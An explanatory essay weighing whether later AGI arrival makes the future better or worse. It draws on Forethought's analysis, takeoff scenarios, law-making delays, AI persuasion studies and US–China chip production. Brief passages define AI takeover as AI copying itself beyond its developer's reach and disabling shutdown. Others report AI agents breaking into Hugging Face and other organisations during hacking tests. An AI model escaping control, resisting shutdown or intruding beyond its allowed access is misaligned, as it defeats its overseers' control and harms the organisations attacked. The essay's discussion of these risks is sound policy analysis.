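# Would a Later AGI Make the Future Better or Worse? Time to Prepare Against a Larger Authoritarian Share

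## What does it mean for AGI to come later, and why might that change the value of the future?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. A single system could do the job of an accountant, a chemist or a software engineer at least as well as a person. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and researchers call their estimates "AI timelines". An early arrival would leave less time to learn how to control such systems. The timing may also affect how good the future is if humans do stay in control. A later AGI would give societies longer to prepare for the upheaval it may bring. But by then, authoritarian states (mainly China), whose rulers don't answer to free elections or independent institutions, may hold more of the most advanced AI.

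William MacAskill and Mia Taylor weigh these two effects against each other in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note published to invite criticism by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. They wrote it for people who want AI to go well and must decide whether to spend their money and careers as if AGI were close or distant. Preventing a disaster is worth more if the future it saves is a good one, so they needed to know how good the long-run future would be for each arrival date, assuming that AI itself does not seize power.

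### From automated research to superintelligence

No exact moment marks the arrival of AGI. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to hikers climbing into a gradually thickening cloud. None of them can say which step took them into it, but they all later agree that they have come out above it. MacAskill and Taylor date their scenarios by a narrower event, fully automated AI R&D, the point at which AI does all the research and engineering needed to build better AI. At a company that had reached this point, AI systems would propose the experiments, write the code, run the training and judge the results without human researchers.

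From then on, better AI helps build still better AI faster, and progress may become very fast. This is called the intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies coming in quick succession.

Takeoff is the period from automated AI R&D to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Its length is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models takeoff from a slightly different starting point, the "automated coder". This is AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters,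 superintelligence arrives one year after the automated coder in the model. Using his colleague Eli Lifland's preferred value for just one setting, how quickly AI gets better at choosing worthwhile experiments, lengthens the gap to 1.75 years.

A short takeoff leaves little time to deal with AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, for instance by copying themselves beyond their developer's reach and disabling the means of shutting them down. It also makes it easier for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the rest of the world. A country would have such an advantage if its AI could disable every rival's defences before the rivals responded.

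### Why a late start may go with a slow takeoff

Three feedback loops could drive an intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the improved AI runs on existing chips. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculation, and existing factories make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories to make more chips for running AI.

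The software loop is the fastest because nothing physical has to change. A company can try a new training method on its own machines as soon as someone thinks of it, whereas a new chip design takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build. MacAskill and Taylor, drawing on the earlier Forethought paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add that AI will probably automate the faster loops earlier. If the software loop can drive an explosion by itself, the explosion comes early and fast. But if each software discovery makes the next so much harder to find that progress stalls, the explosion comes later and more slowly, because it depends on making new chips and building factories.

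MacAskill and Taylor also give a more general reason. If each small improvement in AI is harder, slower or more expensive than people now expect, it will take longer both to reach automated research and to get from there to superintelligence.

Both arguments are about what we could infer from AGI arriving late, not about delay itself slowing progress. A world that has automated both chip factories and software research has more ways to speed up than one that has automated only software research, so if software progress were equally easy in both, the later explosion would be faster. A late arrival therefore points to a slower explosion only to the extent that AGI comes late because it is hard to build.

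### The worlds of 2027, 2035 and 2045

In the short scenario, AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, very probably first by one of today's leading American companies. Software drives the intelligence explosion and capabilities rise quickly, which raises the chance that one government or company gains a decisive strategic advantage. The world looks much as it did when MacAskill and Taylor wrote in January 2026. Businesses and governments outside the software industry make only limited use of AI, the US government has not invested heavily in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement covers AI. People would have little time to use human-level AI on the problems it brings before superintelligence followed.

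In the medium scenario, set at the end of 2035, the United States is still more likely to lead, but MacAskill and Taylor see a substantial possibility that China is ahead, especially if it has learned to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken today's American leaders. AI at the level of early 2026 has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and officials, firms and ordinary people have grown used to it. It has sped up science and perhaps provided better tools for reasoning, but it has also produced propaganda and increased the danger of engineered diseases. Takeoff is probably slower than it would be in 2027. Ord's picture of 2035 is similar, but he and MacAskill are old collaborators, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions. Ord stresses how much can change in nine years. Large language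 models did not exist nine years ago, and by 2035 American export controls on chips may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

The long scenario ends in 2045, with China and the United States about equally likely to lead. By then, AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. Takeoff is probably the slowest of the three scenarios, slow enough that people might be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the explosion.

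In these sketches, delay has two opposing effects. It helps because institutions can see problems before they need the solutions, use AI that humans still control to help find them, and draw on eight or eighteen more years of science and strategic thinking. But delay also does harm by giving China more influence, since its companies may overtake Western ones and its factories may learn to make the best chips. Late explosions are also more likely to depend on chip production, and MacAskill and Taylor think China may be better than the United States at expanding industry quickly. Their rough calculation ranks 2035 above both 2027 and 2045, so in their view delay helps for a while and then does harm.

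### Harder to build, or held back?

AGI could come later because it proves harder to build than people expect, or because governments or companies deliberately delay it even though it is no harder. MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AGI happens to arrive at different dates, and their argument about difficulty fits AGI that proves hard to build. They do not ask what happens when someone causes the delay, so we can't assume their conclusions hold in that case.

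A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose automating AI R&D takes another 100 units of research, and people complete 50 units a year. Suppose getting from there to superintelligence takes 400 more units, and AI completes 400 a year.

| What happens | Years until automated AI R&D | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 1 |
| Every step takes five times as much work | 10 | 5 |
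| Governments hold research to a fifth of its pace, then lift the limit once AI R&D is automated | 10 | 1 |
| The same, but chips pile up meanwhile and AI works twice as fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| Governments keep the limit in force throughout the takeoff | 10 | 5 |

Automated R&D arrives after ten years in every row but the top one, yet the takeoff that follows lasts from six months to five years. If AGI is hard to build, it stays hard after AI takes over the research. But a limit on research lasts only as long as someone enforces it. If the limit lapses when AI R&D is automated, the takeoff is as fast as it would have been without the delay, and it could be faster if companies kept building data centres in the meantime.

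A chosen slowdown can still produce a slow takeoff if the limits remain in place after automation. Limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, seem suited to this because they constrain both human and AI researchers. The AI Futures Project recently changed its model to simulate the leading company's training runs, partly to estimate the effects of such limits. But the limits would have to hold during the takeoff itself, when the incentive to break them would be strongest.

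So a chosen slowdown still gives institutions extra years to learn, legislate and get used to existing AI, but they cannot count on more warning during the takeoff or a long period in which human-level AI is available to help. The downside may also differ, because technical difficulty holds back every country, whereas a slowdown holds back only those that take part. On the other hand, if the software loop was strong all along, an explosion after a slowdown would depend less on factories, and China's advantage in building them would matter less than in MacAskill and Taylor's 2045 scenario.

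### Where forecasts stand

Forecasts in late 2026 run from next year to the middle of the century and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. By the report's own scoring, two of its ten predictions from the year before came true and five came partly true. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. These updates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they reflect how hard AGI is to build and exclude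 deliberate slowdowns. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. He also cites the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The most distant median date, 2050, comes from LEAP, an expert panel that Lee compares with Benaich's prediction. It is for AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Ord concludes that because informed people disagree this much, nobody should be confident of a narrow range of years.

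When MacAskill and Taylor published their note, the end of 2027 was nearly two years away; it is now about a year away. Forecasters' recent record is a reason to take that date seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, Todd mostly scored predictions about test results and revenue, and forecasters can underestimate progress on those without underestimating progress on automated research.

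The AI Futures Project estimates that AI progress has run at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and full automation of AI R&D would come later. Kokotajlo has short timelines, but by Ord's reading, his forecast from earlier in 2026 put most of the probability of transformative AI after the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. It gave a 28% chance during this term, 35% during the next, and 37% after that.

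## How would more time help society cope, and has it used the time it has had?

Extra years before AGI help only if people use them to prepare, and AI takeover is just one of the things to prepare for. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor name five others, any of which could deprive the future of most of its value even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### What could go wrong with humans in control

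New weapons and war between great powers are the most familiar danger. Very fast research could make it cheap to engineer a pathogen that spreads faster than any natural one and kills nearly everyone it infects. Drones could shrink to the size of an insect, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that one deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Better defences can be dangerous too. A nuclear power with an effective missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so a country that expected its rival to build one might attack before the rival finished it. MacAskill and Taylor fear that any survivors of a war or pandemic would be less democratic, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

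Extreme power concentration means that fewer than about 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials who can desert them, but a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would not face that risk. The contest for such power would probably favour ruthless people. With so few in charge, groups with different values would have fewer chances to make mutually beneficial deals, and few moral views would be considered.

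AI could damage public reasoning by tailoring its arguments to each listener, or by helping people develop false but gripping ideologies. People who know that a machine can argue for anything may also stop listening to all arguments, including sound ones.

A government might, for example, lock in values for centuries by handing its decisions to AI trained on principles that officials had picked in a hurry. Human supporters of a regime die or change their minds, but AI doesn't have to, and its owners can copy it exactly. Two countries could also have AI enforce a treaty permanently, even if both came to regret it.

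Selfish people could also end up with power without any of this happening. A few thousand people might share control and keep every question open, yet care only about themselves, no matter how long they reflected.

Speed makes all five problems harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events and technology of the century after 1925 coming ten times as fast, while people still think and parliaments still meet at their old pace. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

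### Why better AI cannot solve all of it later

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that society can leave some problems for superintelligence to solve and concentrate first on making it safe. Nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences will probably arrive late in the explosion, so most work on them can wait. But other problems arrive too early for this. Someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before superintelligence exists, and superintelligence could not then restore the old balance of power because the new rulers would control it.

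Some preparation is also slow, however good the advice. Countries take years to negotiate treaties. Voters and company boards choose leaders for several years at a time, so they may choose the people in charge of superintelligence long before it arrives. Early rules can also last. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Other solutions are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper argues that each side would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having it all. Both options give the same average share, so a government that valued every additional share equally would have no preference. The guarantee is better if extra resources are worth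 less to those who already have plenty. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is a 20% chance of a value of 1, which is worth 0.2.

Once one side has won, it has no such reason to share. On the same scale, giving up a fifth of everything would cut the value the winner gets from 1 to about 0.89 and gain it nothing. A later AGI therefore gives the two countries more time to make this bargain, but only while both think they might lose.

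### Earlier warning

MacAskill and Taylor think the earlier warning from a slow takeoff helps most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. They rank catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public reasoning and, last, the corruption of values.

The ranking makes sense given who would benefit from each problem. Almost nobody wants a pandemic, so a credible warning gets governments, hospitals and drug companies working towards the same goal. A warning that AI could help a small group seize power also reaches people who would like to belong to that group. A government sure of its own ideology would consider it a success to lock that ideology in.

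Warning helps most with the risk of catastrophe, but delay may still increase that risk. Each extra year before superintelligence is another year in which someone might release a pathogen or start a war while defences are still weak. MacAskill and Taylor both put the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe slightly lower for each later date, and MacAskill's reason is that the dangerous period lasts longer.

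Governments have had some warning of AI's dangers but made limited use of it. Amodei, who wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to become capable of helping to make biological weapons, while most policymakers saw it as more like the latest consumer app. No one knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so laws written then might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the evidence became undeniable in 2026, when the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, made clear how much harm advanced AI could do to computer security. He estimates that policy is still at least a year behind. Amodei has campaigned for many of the policies he considers overdue, so he is not a neutral judge of the delay.

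Companies' promises also lapsed before the danger became visible. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

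Anthropic paused some work even though it had already withdrawn its promise to do so, which suggests that accidents influence companies more than written pledges do. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The federal government's main response by the end of September was a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

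### AI workers for public institutions

A slow takeoff would also give institutions more time to use human-level AI. Once AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without recruiting or training anyone. Governments could use this labour to work on vaccines, devise ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty, or search military software for hidden instructions.

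This helps most where expert work is scarce. It helps less with disputes about who should hold power, where governments usually have enough analysis but can't agree.

It also matters how long institutions have this labour before superintelligence arrives. Suppose a regulator gets 10,000 AI analysts for one month. They do about 830 years' worth of analysis, but the regulator's directors have only a month to read the results and act on them. If the regulator has the analysts for two years, the directors can try a rule, watch companies find a way round it and write a better one. The extra time for human decisions may be worth more than the extra analysis.

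Public institutions would need to be able to use the AI. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* appeared in March 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, the US Government Accountability Office (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, though this count does not measure how much work the AI does. Meanwhile, Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies.

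Unless governments change their rules on purchasing and confidential data, AI companies will have human-level AI labour before governments do, and will have strong reason to use it to build better AI. A later AGI gives officials more time to change those rules before takeoff. But as the example of the lapsed research limit showed, a deliberate slowdown that ends at automation would give them no extra time to use the labour itself.

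### Years of research and law-making

Some of the research that a later AGI would leave time for has barely begun. MacAskill and Taylor note that researchers have publicly analysed AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years. The same is true of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one task after another to AI until they have little influence left.

Research may be most useful for the problems that advance warning does least to solve. For example, a government can see value lock-in coming and still not know which values deserve to last, or how to keep the question open. Decades of argument and experiment might help with that, but an accident won't settle it.

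Laws also take time, and their dates give a better idea of how much. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass three state laws on AI transparency: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

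| Rules | Legislature's vote | Start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | about 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | June 2025 | January 2027 | about 19 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | March 2024 | December 2027 | about 45 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery | March 2024 | August 2028 | about 53 months |

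If companies fully automate AI R&D at the end of 2027, the EU's rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for 29 days, and its rules for products will not start for another seven months. A new law passed in mid-2027 would take effect in early 2029 on New York's timetable. It would take effect before the end of 2027 only on a timetable like California's.

Anthropic now wants the United States to go beyond transparency. Under its proposal, outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any that failed. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, so such a law is much more plausible by 2035 than by 2027.

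The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 80 months before the stand-alone duties are due to apply. If it proposed another law in January 2027 and that law took as long, the new duties would start in September 2033, leaving two years to find and correct mistakes before the end of 2035. New York could pass a law, see how it worked and replace it several times.

But legislators can also use the time to delay. Companies originally had to meet the EU's stand-alone duties from August 2026, and the postponement gives them another 16 months. Eight more years would make better laws possible but would also give opponents more time to weaken them.

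### Living with AI before AGI arrives

Years of everyday use would give officials and companies experience with AI before they need to act quickly. People could also use AI to find policies that suit them, negotiate agreements and detect disease outbreaks. MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect such benefits to outweigh the harms from propaganda and engineered diseases.

AI adoption is rising steadily in the United States. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). It was 25.0% at the start of November, but by then the bureau had replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison, *The U.S.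 Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

At the pace of the past year, about 35% of businesses would be using AI by the end of 2027 and nearly all by the end of 2035. Adoption rarely grows at a steady pace for that long, but even if growth slowed considerably, far more businesses would be using AI at the later date.

AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison found that an average of 40.7% used AI over the six surveys to early October. In the spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that half of adults used generative AI outside work by November 2025, and 41% of workers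 used it at work.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for firms, with more than half having paid for an AI product by September 2026. Many firms can use AI without paying for it, so we would expect fewer firms to pay for it than to use it. The two sources therefore probably cover different groups of businesses.

A business that uses AI for some of its work is still far from ready for AGI. A Census supplement covers 15 business functions, such as marketing and finance, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer. A shop that writes its advertisements with AI learns something about the technology, but little that would help in an intelligence explosion.

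### AI that persuades and AI that informs

Everyday use of AI could do the most good and the most harm in public reasoning. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI can change people's minds. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

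Compared with the control group, randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers shifted it by 6.9 and the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 after choosing the topics and preparing for hours. AI shifted opinion by about 13 points.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI still won by about 4 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

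This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restrictions. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

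AI also did better than professional canvassers in another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded, though. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had agreed to take part in a survey, whereas most people would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger's chatbot.

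AI can use the same ability to correct mistakes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people talked with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), AI drafted statements summarizing a group's views on a divisive issue. Participants preferred the AI's drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

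Practice alone may not protect people from AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier research finding that messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. The effect of one conversation fades, so regular use could matter more than any single exchange, and wider adoption would increase people's exposure. Extra years would help if developers and regulators used them to make AI more accurate and to stop a few companies or governments from deciding what it argues for. Otherwise, more people could come to rely on systems whose errors they cannot detect.

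### Do people prepare before they can see the danger?

One reason to doubt the value of delay is that societies often act only after something has gone wrong. If so, most of the extra years would pass without much preparation. Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 and the pauses after the Hugging Face attack both fit this pattern.

A slower path to AGI could make matters worse, because if each advance is modest, no single one may convince people that something serious has begun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this a "boiling the frog" problem and suggests agreeing in advance on a warning threshold. For example, governments could treat the intelligence explosion as under way once AI had automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. They would need a reliable way to measure that, and AI companies would hold most of the data.

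Still, early work can prove useful later, even if few people see the need at the time. In 2023, Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Three years later, its researchers helped run the persuasion experiments. California's transparency law was already in force when the 2026 incidents happened. If governments had waited for an accident, they would have had to hire the experts and write the rules afterwards.

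The years ahead may also differ from the years before 2026 because the danger is now easier to see. In the 2035 scenario, people would live for nine more years with AI at least as capable as today's, and they would see its failures as well as its uses. That should give governments more reasons to act, though a single incident does not guarantee that they will. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties still took effect on 27 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, legislators had agreed to the postponement before the attack, and the duties were not designed for that kind of attack.

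The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about gradual adjustment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because organisations have to change too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that AI will suddenly become powerful enough to escape human control.

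They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. This means stronger computer security, better monitoring and several layers of defence, so that one failure does not become a disaster. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies because a mistake or theft at one of them could then do enormous harm. If they are right, society will have time to adapt without anyone deliberately delaying AGI.

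The Census figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code, while most shops and hospitals were still learning to use it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that stronger computer security would have helped.

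Their argument is most convincing for harms that grow as more people use AI, such as fraud and propaganda, because small failures can teach people how to prevent larger ones. It is less convincing for new weapons or a seizure of power, because a single company or government could bring either about before the rest of society had learned much.

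## How far ahead are democracies in AI now, and what does the lead rest on?

A later AGI would reduce democracies' influence only if they are ahead now and could lose that lead. They are ahead by months in the best models and by a factor of about 25 in chip production.

### The lag between American and Chinese models

The most direct way to measure the lead is to compare each side's best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies built every top-scoring model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

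Later tests give similar figures. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. As we would expect, the American agency's estimate is larger than the company's, but not by much. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

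Stanford University's AI Index found the US and China nearly level, with a 2.7% gap between their top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). But a small percentage gap can correspond to several months of progress. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, a gap of 8.7 points, or less than 6%. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap is more than seven months of progress.

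The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that comparing it with the next-lowest or next-highest scoring American model makes the lag too long or too short, respectively. He prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models.

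These comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. The true gap may also be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

### Open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a separate measure from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. The two are easy to confuse because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max on its own servers, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. If an American company released a better one, the open-weight lag would shrink even if no Chinese company had improved.

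Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and 8-point estimates can both be right if the best closed models have recently improved faster than that.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

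The open-weight lag shows how soon a criminal group or a small country could have the same abilities as a leading company. The lag of Chinese models matters more for the balance of power between the United States and China.

### Who has the computing power

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

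Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Other methods put China's share slightly higher. An earlier Epoch AI count of computing clusters as of May 2025 put it at 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% but measures electrical power. Less efficient chips use more power for the same work, so this method can overstate the share of a country that uses them.

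All these figures are uncertain because China reveals little about its data centres. Federal Reserve staff treat their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

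A country's leading AI companies can use only part of its compute to train a model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. A large training run also depends on how many chips a company has in one place. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

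### How an AI chip is made

The American lead in compute depends on companies in several other democracies. Chip production starts with design. Engineers at Nvidia or Huawei arrange billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and write the software that developers need to use the chip. Huawei can design its own chips, but its software is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify for which stage, as techbuzzchina points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

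A factory then uses a lithography machine to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories have to print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more likely to go wrong.

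Fabrication is the whole process of turning a wafer into working chips. Most chip designers leave it to specialist manufacturers called foundries. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Its process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei got round SMIC's limit for a while by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024.

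The processor also needs data as fast as it can calculate. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it from stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to mass-produce it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

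The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a shared base. China has decades of experience with this and can still buy most of the equipment.

China therefore depends on foreign suppliers mainly for lithography machines and HBM. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, above all TSMC. But Epoch AI modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

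### Chinese chip production to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip also has nearly seven times the computing power, so Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter alone, more than twice the compute Huawei is expected to produce all year.

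Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei for now. Of its 2026 chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, and half will use a slower kind of memory. The table shows Epoch AI's projections under different supply assumptions, in millions of H100-equivalents a year.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 | 23 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | nearly 100 |
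| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 | nearly 100 |
| 2030, if China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 | 12–18 | no estimate |

Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Even in its deliberately optimistic 2030 case, Huawei would produce less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

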